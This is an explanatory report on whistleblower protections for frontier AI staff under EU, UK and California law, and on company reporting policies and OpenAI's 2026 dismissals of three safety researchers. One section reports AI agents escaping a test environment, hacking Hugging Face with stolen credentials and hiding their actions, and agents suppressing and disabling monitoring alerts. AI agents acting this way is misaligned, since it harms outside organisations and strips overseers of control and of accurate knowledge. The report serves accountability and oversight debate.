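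A whistleblower can write to the AI Office in any official EU language, attach documents and leave out her name. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, she can then follow the report's progress and answer questions anonymously through a secure inbox. Unlike NASA's analysts, the AI Office can keep asking an anonymous reporter questions as long as she checks the inbox.

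According to AIWI, three designated staff members receive all reports and need the reporter's consent before they share identifying information with third parties. The Office promises to acknowledge reports within seven days and give results within three months, or six at most. It voluntarily adopted the directive's confidentiality standards. AIWI had advised the Office on the tool's policies, so it was not a neutral reviewer. It also acknowledged that it could not verify how the protections worked in practice.

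The software cannot stop a document from giving away who sent it. If four people received a test report and the AI Office asks the company about it, managers may guess who sent it. An engineer can reduce this risk by describing the problem without attaching the report, but the Office will then have less evidence.

An insider also has to choose the right form. The Office runs a separate complaints tool for the public, which requires a name and contact details (European Commission, *AI Act Complaints Tool*). According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), this tool does not handle breaches of the rules for general-purpose models. If she used it to report a frontier model, she could give up her anonymity and still have her complaint rejected.

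The directive gives people who report to EU bodies the same protection as those who report to national authorities. But Koivula and Koch, writing before the tool opened, expected reporters to be best protected if they went through a national authority, which could refer the case to the EU. It is also unclear whether reporters would be free to go public if the AI Office did not respond, because the directive's deadlines apply to employers and national authorities. A lawyer could argue that they would be, since the Office has promised to meet the same deadlines.

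The Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August 2026. Companies that break the rules for these models can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, some of them about model safety and security, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Outsiders cannot tell whether an insider's report prompted any of these questions.

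### The code of practice

In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that companies can follow to show they meet the Act's duties on general-purpose models. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models, which may pose "systemic risks", the Act's term for large-scale risks to areas such as public health and safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code that year, while Meta declined.

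Under the chapter, signatories should promote a healthy risk culture. One example is informing staff every year of the company's whistleblower protection policy and making it easy to find, for instance by publishing it. Another is not retaliating against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks from the company's models and has reasonable grounds to believe it is true. The second example applies even if no law has been broken, so it covers some reports that the directive may not.

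These are only examples, so a signatory could argue that it promotes a healthy culture in other ways. An employee probably could not sue her employer for departing from the code, but the AI Office could treat her dismissal as evidence that the company was not following it.

### Dangers that may not breach EU rules

The AI Act's duties are broad enough that many serious dangers will arguably involve a breach. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Koivula and Koch give the example of an employee who reports that such a model is poorly protected against attack.

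Disagreements about risk are harder. Suppose a safety researcher in Paris finds that a released model gives expert-level help with making a virus more dangerous, but her company has assessed the risk and judged it acceptable. She can argue that the company failed in its duty to reduce the risk. The company will reply that it met the duty and she merely disagrees with its judgement. A court would have to decide whether she had reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, whereas a court applying SB 53 could consider the danger alone.

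Her position would be weaker if the company had not released the model. The Act generally excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, and Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether the directive covers risks that arise only from a company's internal use. The engineer whose unreleased model broke into a business could also argue that the directive applies because the model copied customer records, and the directive separately covers breaches of data protection and network security law.

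The AI Office invites some reports that the directive does not protect. AIWI quotes the office as requesting information on "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust", whether or not they violate the Act. An employee could report such an activity and still have no claim against her employer if she had no reasonable grounds to suspect a breach.

### Employees outside the EU

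The AI Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever the companies are based (amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Many of the people best placed to notice a breach therefore work in California. They can report a breach through the AI Office's tool, but AIWI warns that EU law will not protect them from retaliation.

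California law may not help them either. Section 1102.5 covers violations of American law, and SB 53's list of recipients does not include foreign regulators. An engineer in San Francisco who told the AI Office about a breach of only the AI Act would have to rely largely on anonymity. AIWI suggests that some Americans could gain protection through the Securities and Exchange Commission if the company had misled its shareholders, but this requires a separate procedure and a lawyer's advice.

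It is uncertain whether the directive protects people who work across borders. Koivula and Koch believe it covers both someone who works in the EU under a foreign contract and someone who works abroad under an EU contract. AIWI describes a narrower group, people whose contracts fall under EU law. The directive has no explicit rule on where a whistleblower must work, so an employee who transfers from Dublin to San Francisco has reason to check which country's law governs her new contract.

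### Differences between national laws

By July 2025 every member state had passed a law implementing the directive, according to Koivula and Koch. But a 2024 Commission report had found that several of these laws fell short in which breaches they covered and how they protected against retaliation. The rules on public disclosure also vary, and some authorities do not accept anonymous reports. Article 87 of the AI Act did not remove these differences. If a national law lists the EU rules it covers and the legislature has not added the AI Act, an employer may argue that the employee has no claim under that law.

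Ireland matters especially because several large American technology companies have their European headquarters there. When Koivula and Koch wrote, Ireland had not designated a regulator to receive protected reports about AI. An employee could still report to the Protected Disclosures Commissioner, a general office that OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists in its appendix for Irish staff. Belgium has a federal ombudsman for reports and a separate public institute that offers whistleblowers psychological support, legal assistance and help with legal costs.

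### The United Kingdom

The UK left the EU's legal system at the end of 2020, before the deadline for adopting the directive, and relies mainly on the Employment Rights Act 1996. That Act protects workers who report to their employer or to a "prescribed person", a body on an official list, if the matter falls within that body's remit. The AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, does not appear to be on the list, and no listed body's remit appears to expressly cover frontier AI. The Information Commissioner can receive reports about personal data, and the Health and Safety Executive can receive reports about dangers to the public from work activities, which might include a dangerous model test. A reasonable belief that someone's health or safety is in danger can be enough for protection, even without a breach of the law, if the disclosure is in the public interest.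 An employee at Google DeepMind in London might therefore be able to lawfully report a danger but have no regulator clearly responsible for it.

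## AI companies publish their reporting policies, 2025 to 2026

In July 2025, six leading AI companies said publicly that they had policies for employees who report wrongdoing, but only OpenAI had published its policy. That month, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) began a campaign asking Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI to publish theirs. Anthropic published part of its policy in December, and in January 2026 OpenAI replaced its three-page policy with a 13-page one. Employees of both companies could then show the published policies to a lawyer or anyone else.

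### What the campaign asked for

More than 35 signatories joined the campaign, among them former AI company employees, legal experts and academics, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). The campaign page, AIWI's *AI Companies*, sorts companies by how much they disclose:

- **Level 0:** the company states that it has a policy, promises in general terms not to retaliate, and gives a contact address.
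- **Level 1:** it publishes the policy itself, including who can report, what they can report, who investigates, how long that takes and whether employees can enforce the policy in court.
- **Level 2:** it also publishes evidence of how the system works, such as the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, complaints of retaliation and how many reporters later left.

AIWI asked every company to reach at least Level 1. It argued that a reporting policy describes procedures and contains no trade secrets, so a company loses nothing to competitors by publishing it. Companies in other industries already publish theirs, including the chip equipment maker ASML and the brewer Heineken. AIWI also cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics on their whistleblowing cases.

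The levels measure how much a company discloses, not how good its policy is. A company could reach Level 2 by publishing figures showing that most people who report concerns lose their jobs. AIWI also applies Level 1 generously. Its description of that level includes a clear statement that the policy gives individuals enforceable rights. OpenAI's policy has no such statement, but AIWI rates the company as meeting Level 1.

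One company responded by sending AIWI a cease-and-desist letter. Karl Koch, who leads AIWI, described the letter in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* but declined to name the company because he was still trying to work with it. The Information also reported the letter without naming the sender. Only Koch has described the letter publicly, so the company's side of the dispute is unknown.

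### What AI staff know about their own channels

AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier AI companies and ran an anonymous survey. It concluded that a large share did not know about their company's internal reporting system or did not understand it. One respondent was uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for using the official channel and thought open retaliation, such as dismissal, was less likely. A former insider claimed that managers automatically learned which of their staff had taken whistleblowing training.

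AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed or surveyed, so its findings show that such worries exist but not how common they are. The companies could find out through anonymous staff surveys, but none has published one. The answers do give a practical reason to publish the policies, because an employee who fears that asking for the policy will mark her as a troublemaker can read a public copy at home.

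AIWI also cites figures on the risks of reporting internally. According to the 2021 report of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), about 75% of the people who won its rewards had first raised the matter inside their companies. In 95% of the retaliation cases that the SEC documented, the person had reported internally first. The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, therefore urges insiders to be very careful with company channels.

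The 95% figure alone does not show that internal reports are riskier than external ones. If most whistleblowers go to their employer first, they will make up most of the retaliation cases even if the risk is the same. The gap between 75% and 95% may reflect some extra risk, but the first figure covers people who won rewards and the second covers people who suffered retaliation. A company also cannot punish an employee for a confidential SEC report that it never learns about.

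The US Supreme Court has ruled that the anti-retaliation rules of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main federal law on financial whistleblowers, do not protect someone who reports only to her employer. An engineer who tells OpenAI's hotline that the company has misled its investors must also tell the SEC to get that protection.

### The Future of Life Institute's scores

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies on their safety practices. In late 2025 it sent them a questionnaire about whistleblowing and scored their policies out of 10. Google averaged 4.9, OpenAI 4.8, Anthropic 4.7, Meta 2.2 and xAI 1.0. Among Chinese companies, Alibaba averaged 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai scored zero (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

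Google and Anthropic matched OpenAI even though neither had published a full policy, because the institute gave credit for what companies claimed in their answers. Some of that credit looks too generous. For example, the institute gave OpenAI full marks for protecting responsible disclosures to the media. OpenAI had ticked the box for full protection of reports to outsiders, including journalists (Future of Life Institute, 2025). But its accompanying note mentioned only government agencies, and its policy does not generally protect disclosures to the press.

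The low scores are more informative because companies had good reason to mention their strengths. No company earned any points for acknowledging reports within seven days, letting reporters appeal, watching for retaliation for a year after an investigation, or measuring whether its system worked. Meta got full marks for its anonymous hotline, which an outside firm runs, but zero on every question specific to AI safety.

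The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, graded nine companies on governance and accountability, a category that includes reporting policies. No company received more than a B, and four failed. The category also covers other matters, such as corporate structure, so the grades give only a rough comparison of reporting policies.

### OpenAI's policy of January 2026

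OpenAI's current policy, dated 12 January 2026, covers employees, interns, agents, the "extended workforce" and anyone else who provides services to the company. This would include a self-employed biologist on a three-month contract, whom SB 53 does not protect, and perhaps the staff of an outside testing firm. The policy mentions former employees only in its appendix for the European Union. Extended workers must report first to their own employer if the matter is not an emergency and involves no OpenAI employee.

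The policy divides reports into misconduct and "AI Safety Concerns". Misconduct is conduct that breaks a law, a regulation or an OpenAI policy, or that endangers workplace health and safety. An AI Safety Concern is any good-faith concern that a product, model or service could harm customers, other people or society. Examples include gaps in red-teaming, weak safeguards against known misuse, and new risks from a model's growing abilities. This definition fills the largest gap in the October 2024 policy, which recognised safety concerns only where someone had broken a rule.

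OpenAI forbids retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, helps a colleague do so, takes part in an investigation or refuses to join in misconduct. Its definition of retaliation includes subtle forms, such as a pattern of isolating someone, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". A manager who gives a poor review to someone who raised a concern will naturally describe it as honest feedback, and the policy does not specify who has to prove what.

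OpenAI's policy also defines good faith more narrowly than everyday usage does. An employee must have a "reasonable belief" that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention. The policy may therefore not protect a new team member who sincerely mistakes a faulty test for a catastrophe, and SB 53 may not either. OpenAI describes only knowingly false or misleading reports as bad faith, so an honest but unreasonable mistake fits neither definition.

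#### Reports to authorities and to the press

OpenAI strongly encourages people to report internally, but its policy lets them go to an outside authority at any time without telling the company first. The authorities it lists include Congress, which SB 53 does not clearly cover. The policy also lists the California attorney general's hotline for both violations of SB 53 and "potentially catastrophic safety issues", so an employee can call without identifying a broken law.

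These rights do not cover disclosures to newspapers or private organisations. When it published the policy, OpenAI (2026) explained that confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former employees to reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. The policy lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties and mishandling of restricted data as misconduct. That limit became important in autumn 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over their handling of sensitive information. Koch (2026) reports in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the researchers dispute the accusation.

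Staff in the EU have somewhat wider rights. The appendix to OpenAI's policy lists the situations in which EU law may protect a public disclosure, such as going to a journalist. The policy lists no such situations for staff in San Francisco.

#### The anonymous line

Staff can contact OpenAI's Integrity Line by voice or in writing without giving their names. Investigators can send questions back through the line, as they can with the AI Office's tool. OpenAI says it has no access to metadata that would reveal who is writing.

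The revision seems to have removed the 2024 policy's ban on trying to identify anonymous reporters. The 2026 text does not repeat the ban, though in it the company promises to respect requests for anonymity and to share information only with people who need it. Trying to identify a reporter might still count as retaliation if the aim is to discourage that person. But a manager who compares a report's wording with old emails out of curiosity may not breach the current policy, though he would have breached the 2024 one.

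#### How OpenAI handles misconduct

A misconduct report can go to a manager, Compliance, human resources, Legal, the security investigators or the Integrity Line. OpenAI then follows a set procedure:

1. It aims to acknowledge the report within two business days.
2. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the report to a suitable team, usually an investigation team if the report credibly alleges a breach of law or policy. It may also tell the board's audit committee, depending on how serious the allegation is.
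3. The investigator collects documents, interviews the people involved and decides whether anyone broke a law or policy.
4. The investigator discusses the findings with human resources and others who need to know, and then agrees the outcome with "the appropriate manager".
5. The company gives the reporter an update within 30 days of her report, unless there are extenuating circumstances, and tells her when it has resolved the matter.
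6. In some cases, including those about retaliation, it may contact her again 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes to ask whether anyone has retaliated.

This is a considerable improvement on 2024, when the policy set no deadlines. The weakest step is the agreement with a manager, because the policy does not specify who chooses the manager or what happens if the investigator and the manager disagree.

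### Why safety concerns get less than misconduct

The policy's section on AI Safety Concerns does not include these deadlines, the conflict-of-interest check or the later check for retaliation, all of which belong to the misconduct procedure. Compliance reviews each concern with specialists and notifies the person who raised it once the review ends. OpenAI states that it does not consider the safety process a formal investigation.

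In its review, Compliance tries to establish only whether the right people are making, or have made, the decision with enough information. It can then leave the decision where it is or pass the concern to senior leaders, the company's internal Safety Advisory Group, or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

Suppose a researcher at OpenAI finds that an unreleased model gives expert-level help with making a virus more dangerous. If her manager withheld the results from the people deciding on the launch, the review should reveal this and get the results to them. But if those people had read the results and judged the risk acceptable, Compliance could close the matter without anyone reconsidering their judgment.

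OpenAI has a reasonable case for treating the two kinds of report differently. Researchers argue about risk every day, and a company could not function if each disagreement led to a formal inquiry. Compliance staff are also poorly qualified to overrule specialists on the dangers of a virus. But the board committee could commission an independent technical opinion, and the policy gives the researcher no right to take her concern to the committee herself. She has to persuade Compliance, which manages the Integrity Line, chooses the specialists and decides whether the concern goes any further. The policy does not require the specialists to come from outside the team whose decision she is questioning.

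Some reports fit both categories. OpenAI lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out how it manages severe risks from its models, as an example of an AI Safety Concern. Ignoring that framework also violates California's SB 53, and a breach of law is misconduct. The policy does not specify which procedure applies, so an employee who wants an investigation and a deadline has good reason to report the noncompliance as a suspected violation of state law.

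SB 53 requires monthly updates, which partly make up for the missing deadlines, but only for covered employees. An employee with a smaller concern, such as a model that gives dangerous medical advice, has to rely on the company's policy alone.

### What AIWI found fixed and unfixed

AIWI had reviewed the 2024 policy with outside experts, sent OpenAI 13 recommendations and discussed them with the company's leadership. OpenAI replied that it was already revising the policy, so it is unclear how much AIWI influenced the revision. Two weeks after the revised policy was published, AIWI released a preliminary assessment, *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). AIWI judged that OpenAI had wholly or partly met eight of the recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical, and called the revised policy the most comprehensive of any frontier AI company.

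AIWI credited OpenAI with three main changes. Compliance had taken over the central role in the reporting process, which eased the group's worry that company lawyers controlled it. AI safety had become a separate category, and people who filed reports could expect an acknowledgement and an update by set deadlines. AIWI overstated the improvement for people with safety concerns by describing these deadlines as if they applied to every report.

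Several problems remained:

- The policy does not give employees rights they can enforce in court. AIWI warns that the standard terms of at-will employment usually override promises in company policies.
- It offers no appeal, and no direct route to the board's safety committee for someone who disagrees with the outcome.
- It does not show how far Compliance is independent of Legal, human resources and senior executives.
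- Only the EU appendix requires a reporter's consent before the company reveals her identity.
- OpenAI does not promise to measure how well the system works or to report on it to the board, staff or public.
- It could claim legal privilege over its internal discussions of a report, which would keep them out of a retaliation lawsuit.

AIWI also compared the policy with SB 53 and found no commitment in the policy to monthly updates, quarterly reports to officers and directors, annual notices of employees' rights, or a separate route for complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI may well do what the law requires, but an employee who reads only the policy will not learn that she can demand a monthly update.

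OpenAI went beyond the statute by opening its anonymous line to everyone the policy covers. A salesperson who hears that the company has concealed an injury can therefore use the same line as a member of the safety team.

Despite the praise, AIWI recommended that insiders at OpenAI or any other AI company consult an independent lawyer before raising a high-stakes concern internally. It thought that well-informed employees might avoid the channel for reports about senior leaders or catastrophic risks, which are the cases the company most needs to hear about.

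### Anthropic's narrower policy

The policy that Anthropic published in December 2025 covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing severe risks from its models. AIWI called it a partial whistleblowing policy because Anthropic handles violations of law and other misconduct under separate rules that it had not published. Employees can look up what to do in the published policy if they believe the company skipped a required safety test, but they have to find the internal documents if they believe it misled a regulator about something outside the framework.

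Anthropic wrote the policy for employees and board members, but the policy seems to let research partners and outside evaluators use the channel too. AIWI planned to ask how far that coverage extends. If it includes evaluators, they would have a recognised way, which SB 53 does not give them, to tell the company that its staff had broken the framework.

Reports go through an anonymous system run by NAVEX, a hotline company, to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan. Reports about the officer's own behaviour go to the company's president. The officer knows the framework well and can act quickly. But he also oversees it, so a report that Anthropic broke the framework will often imply that his oversight failed, even if it is about someone else's actions. The exception for reports about his own behaviour may not cover such reports.

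The scope of the channel also depends on what the framework requires. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the Future of Life Institute's finding that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments. When a company removes a commitment, its employees can no longer report a breach of it. OpenAI's definition of an AI Safety Concern avoids this problem because a concern qualifies if a model could cause harm, even if no one broke a commitment.

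Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic committed to checking compliance with its policy through ongoing monitoring and internal and external reviews, which AIWI described as a first for a frontier AI company. Anthropic had also informally given METR some information about how staff used the reporting channel. If it published such figures regularly, it would become the first AI company to reach Level 2.

AIWI also praised Anthropic for publishing its reporting policy without a scandal or pressure from regulators. The point about regulators is debatable because Governor Newsom had signed SB 53 less than three months earlier, though the law does not require companies to publish their reporting policies. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had lobbied against bills with whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. Anthropic did, however, support SB 53.

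In its answers to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic described much broader protection than its published policy offers. It said it protected former employees, contractors, suppliers, academic partners and people who help a whistleblower. It also said it covered reports of misleading statements to regulators and evaluators. Anthropic said it used no contract terms that could deter former staff from disclosing safety concerns. These claims may be accurate, but outsiders could not check them against the unpublished rules.

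Anthropic may have widened its public policy since. By July 2026, its *Voluntary Commitments* web page listed a "Whistleblowing and Anti-retaliation Policy", a title that no longer refers only to the framework. In June, AIWI still rated only OpenAI as meeting Level 1 on its campaign page, either because it considered Anthropic's policy too limited or because it had not updated the table.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft

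Google DeepMind relies on Google's public code of conduct, in which Google tells employees and the extended workforce where to take concerns and promises that they will not suffer retaliation. Google also has unpublished internal whistleblowing policies. It told the Future of Life Institute that these require an acknowledgement within seven days, updates within 30 and a final outcome within 90. If the company misses a deadline, the person who raised the concern may take it to the company's leaders or to a regulator. Google also said that its whistleblowing team includes AI experts.

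On paper, these would be the best terms at any of the companies, and they include the deadlines for safety concerns that OpenAI's policy lacks. But the institute was apparently unconvinced, giving Google no points for the seven-day acknowledgement and only two out of 10 for feedback within three months. Fortune (2025) reported that Max Tegmark, the institute's president, still cited Google's openness about its whistleblower policy as a sign of progress. Google had answered detailed questions, which some rivals did not, but an employee cannot hold the company to its survey answers.

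Meta's code of conduct refers to a "Whistleblower and Complaint Policy", but the Future of Life Institute could not find a public copy. The code does explain how employees can raise concerns and how the company investigates them, and it links to an anonymous hotline. In December 2025 Meta was the only one of five American companies that did not answer the institute's survey. Neither Meta nor Google's parent company, Alphabet, responded when Transformer asked whether they would publish their policies.

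xAI has stated publicly that its employees can raise concerns with government agencies about "imminent threats to public safety". Its unpublished policy covers only violations of law, by its own account, and sets no deadlines. Staff can report to a manager, the legal department, human resources or a regulator. An xAI researcher who finds a catastrophic danger that breaks no law would therefore have to rely on SB 53 and not on any promise from her employer.

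Mistral has disclosed that it has a policy but has published only fragments of it. Because Mistral is a French company, France's version of the EU's whistleblower directive gives its staff legal rights and deadlines regardless of company policy. AIWI does not rate Microsoft, and the institute left it out of its 2025 comparison, so neither group has assessed how Microsoft would handle a report about a dangerous model.

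OpenAI's website still had the January 2026 policy in July, and neither OpenAI nor these five companies appear to have published a new one by December. The table combines evidence of different ages and quality. OpenAI's entries come from its published policy. Anthropic's come from AIWI's account of its December 2025 policy, except that the entry on external reports comes from the survey answer and the entry on deadlines from the institute's score. The entries for Google DeepMind and xAI rest mostly on their own unverified survey answers, and those for Meta on the institute's scores.

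| Company | People covered | External reports | Anonymity | Deadlines | Board access | Outcome data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Employees, interns, contractors and other service providers; more groups in the EU | Free to any authority, without notice to the company | Anonymous line with two-way messages | Misconduct: 2 business days and 30 days. Safety concerns: none | Only if Compliance passes the concern on | None |
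| Anthropic | Employees and board members; apparently research partners and evaluators | Claims full protection | Anonymous line run by NAVEX | None found in 2025 | Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the president if they concern him | None published; has promised monitoring |
| Google DeepMind | Claims to cover current and former staff, contractors, suppliers, partners and helpers | Claims full protection | Claims technical safeguards | Claims 7, 30 and 90 days | Claims staff can report to a board member or committee | None |
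| Meta | Scored 2 out of 10 | Scored 5 out of 10 | Anonymous line with two-way messages | None found | Scored 5 out of 10 for a separate route for complaints about executives | None |
| xAI | Scored 2 out of 10 | Claims to protect reports to a competent regulator | Allowed, without specific safeguards | None | None listed | None |
| Mistral | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | None |
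| Microsoft | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated |

Companies could object that publishing outcome data would expose the people who report, because so few raise grave safety concerns in any one year. That is a good reason to withhold descriptions of individual cases, but a weaker one to withhold company-wide annual totals, such as how many safety concerns were received, how many reached the board and how many of the people who raised them still worked there a year later.

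## Dismissals at OpenAI and California's lawsuit in autumn 2026

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, one of two outside organisations that OpenAI had let investigate how its models broke into Hugging Face. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the same break-in. OpenAI says it dismissed the three for mishandling sensitive information, while they believe it punished them for their work on safety. Part of the dispute is about how freely employees may talk to an outside evaluator their employer has invited in, which California's whistleblower laws leave open.

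### Would the law have protected a report of the Hugging Face break-in?

The break-in began during a security test in July 2026. Hundreds of agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from the test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software vulnerability, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI has said that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The state alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. An employee who noticed those signs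 could have raised the alarm before the attack.

It is uncertain whether the attack was a critical safety incident under SB 53. Nobody reported an injury, which rules out the two categories that require one. The category for catastrophic risks fits better, because the agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But that category also requires a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage. A lawyer could argue that a more destructive attack on Hugging Face might have spread widely, because many companies use software hosted there. OpenAI could reply that its agents were only looking for information to complete their task.

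The remaining category covers deception that subverts a developer's controls and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. The agents tried to hide what they had done, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report. If they were hiding it from OpenAI's monitoring, the attack could qualify even though nobody was hurt. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception would probably not apply, since this was a test of hacking ability. Another disclosure by OpenAI may fit the category better. In early October, the company reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

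An employee would not have needed to settle any of this to be protected. Section 1107.1 would have covered a report to her manager or the attorney general if her job included managing such risks and she had reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk created a specific and substantial danger. After the attack, she could have cited the agents' skill, their number and their attempts at concealment as grounds for this belief. In the weeks before, she might have known only that some agents had reached the internet, and a court could have found that this did not give her reasonable cause to believe there was a risk of 50 deaths.

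Her legal position would have been stronger if OpenAI had violated its published safety framework, because section 1102.5 would then have protected her report. The state alleges that the company violated its internal policies, but these may not have been part of the framework.

Neither section would have protected an employee who warned Hugging Face directly. Hugging Face is a private company, so it is not a protected recipient, although it was the organisation best placed to shut the agents out.

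### OpenAI's account of the dismissals

OpenAI did not name the researchers in its first statement. It said it had parted ways with three people who had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

After the researchers went public on 8 October, OpenAI published a longer note from its research leaders, which The Indian Express (2026) reproduces. The leaders wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. They denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns or speaking out, and said that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They also said that the company encouraged critical debate and would remain "extremely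 forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith.

OpenAI told NPR that all three researchers had violated its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It later referred to a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. In these statements, OpenAI did not identify the information, its recipients or the policies it said they had broken. The company said it generally keeps employment matters private. This is common practice, and publishing accusations against former staff can also expose an employer to a defamation claim, so OpenAI's silence on these details is weak evidence either way.

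The researchers' earlier public statements give OpenAI some support. Before his dismissal, Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy to be allowed to say so. Balesni had written, while still an employee, that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Wang had signed a petition, supported by over a thousand employees of leading AI companies, asking the US government to slow AI development. OpenAI evidently tolerated such public criticism in the summer, but that does not establish why it dismissed the researchers in October.

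### The researchers' account

Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He was told "verbally" that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but he said that talking to METR "was my job". He also said that nobody explained what he had said or done, or when, and that he received nothing in writing.

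He believes the real reason was a concern he had been raising for months about monitorability, which is how well people can check what a model is doing by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Some new designs do more of this reasoning in a form people cannot read. The three researchers said they had warned colleagues that such designs could make models more capable but harder to understand or control.

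Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving monitorability. He wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to third-party safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. According to the researchers' open letter, as Financial Express describes it, he kept his managers informed, removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, and had support from board members and executives.

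Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI told her it had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and her phone mixed its messages with her own. When she no longer needed access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department did not. She then opened a sensitive email by mistake, told the executive immediately and asked IT again. If this is accurate, she made the kind of good-faith mistake that OpenAI says it forgives. The company has said only that its investigation found more than the researchers had described.

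All three denied leaking information to the news outlet The Information about designs that are harder to monitor, or dealing with outsiders beyond the scope of their jobs. They also wrote that OpenAI had been making its policies in real time during the Hugging Face investigation, which had no precedent.

### The phones and the Signal chats

The Wall Street Journal gives the most detailed account of OpenAI's inquiry, in an article republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. It reports that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking information about the internal design of its models to an outside safety researcher. In September, the company's security team called them into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Security officers saw that some of the three had switched on disappearing messages in their chats with that researcher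 on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. About a week later, OpenAI summoned all three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

Korbak told the newspaper that OpenAI accused him of a breach of trust because he had "interacted with a third party through unsanctioned channels". This is slightly more specific than his first public account, and it suggests the company may have objected to his use of Signal as well as to anything he wrote there.

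The report does not establish that any of the three leaked a model's design, that the chats contained confidential material, or that anyone used disappearing messages to hide wrongdoing. Security-conscious people often use disappearing messages so that a phone thief cannot read old conversations. But these messages also prevent a company from checking what an employee sent, and OpenAI could reasonably object to discussions of its work that left no record.

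Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. The arrest gave OpenAI another reason to worry about leaks, but the report does not connect the researchers to that case.

Section 980 of California's Labor Code generally forbids employers to request employees' personal messages, but it makes an exception for messages that an employer reasonably believes are relevant to an investigation of misconduct. OpenAI would presumably rely on that exception. Whether it applied would depend on what evidence the company had against the three before asking for their phones.

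### Why talking to METR is not an external report

METR is a non-profit organisation with no public powers, and neither section 1102.5 nor section 1107.1 lists private evaluators among the recipients of protected reports. Both sections protect reports to certain colleagues with authority to investigate a problem, but METR's staff are not OpenAI employees, even when OpenAI has asked them to investigate. If OpenAI dismissed Korbak only because of what he told METR, these sections would probably not protect him, even if the information was important to safety.

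The researchers could still use other arguments:

- **Their internal warnings.** The three raised concerns about new model designs inside the company. If they raised them with managers, those reports went to protected recipients. Korbak and Balesni, at least, were probably covered employees, given their work. They would have to show reasonable cause to believe that less readable models created a specific and substantial danger, or that OpenAI had broken SB 53's rules. The July attack would help them, because it showed what agents could do when nobody was watching closely.
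- **Permission.** OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR. If he shared only what that job required, he did not break a confidentiality duty. This would not turn the conversations into protected disclosures, but it would undermine the company's stated reason for dismissing him.
- **Suspected reports to government.** Section 1102.5 also protects an employee whom the employer believes has gone to the authorities or may do so. METR has testified to Congress, as Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, mentions. If internal emails showed that managers feared the researchers' information would reach officials, the three might have a claim. No such evidence is public.
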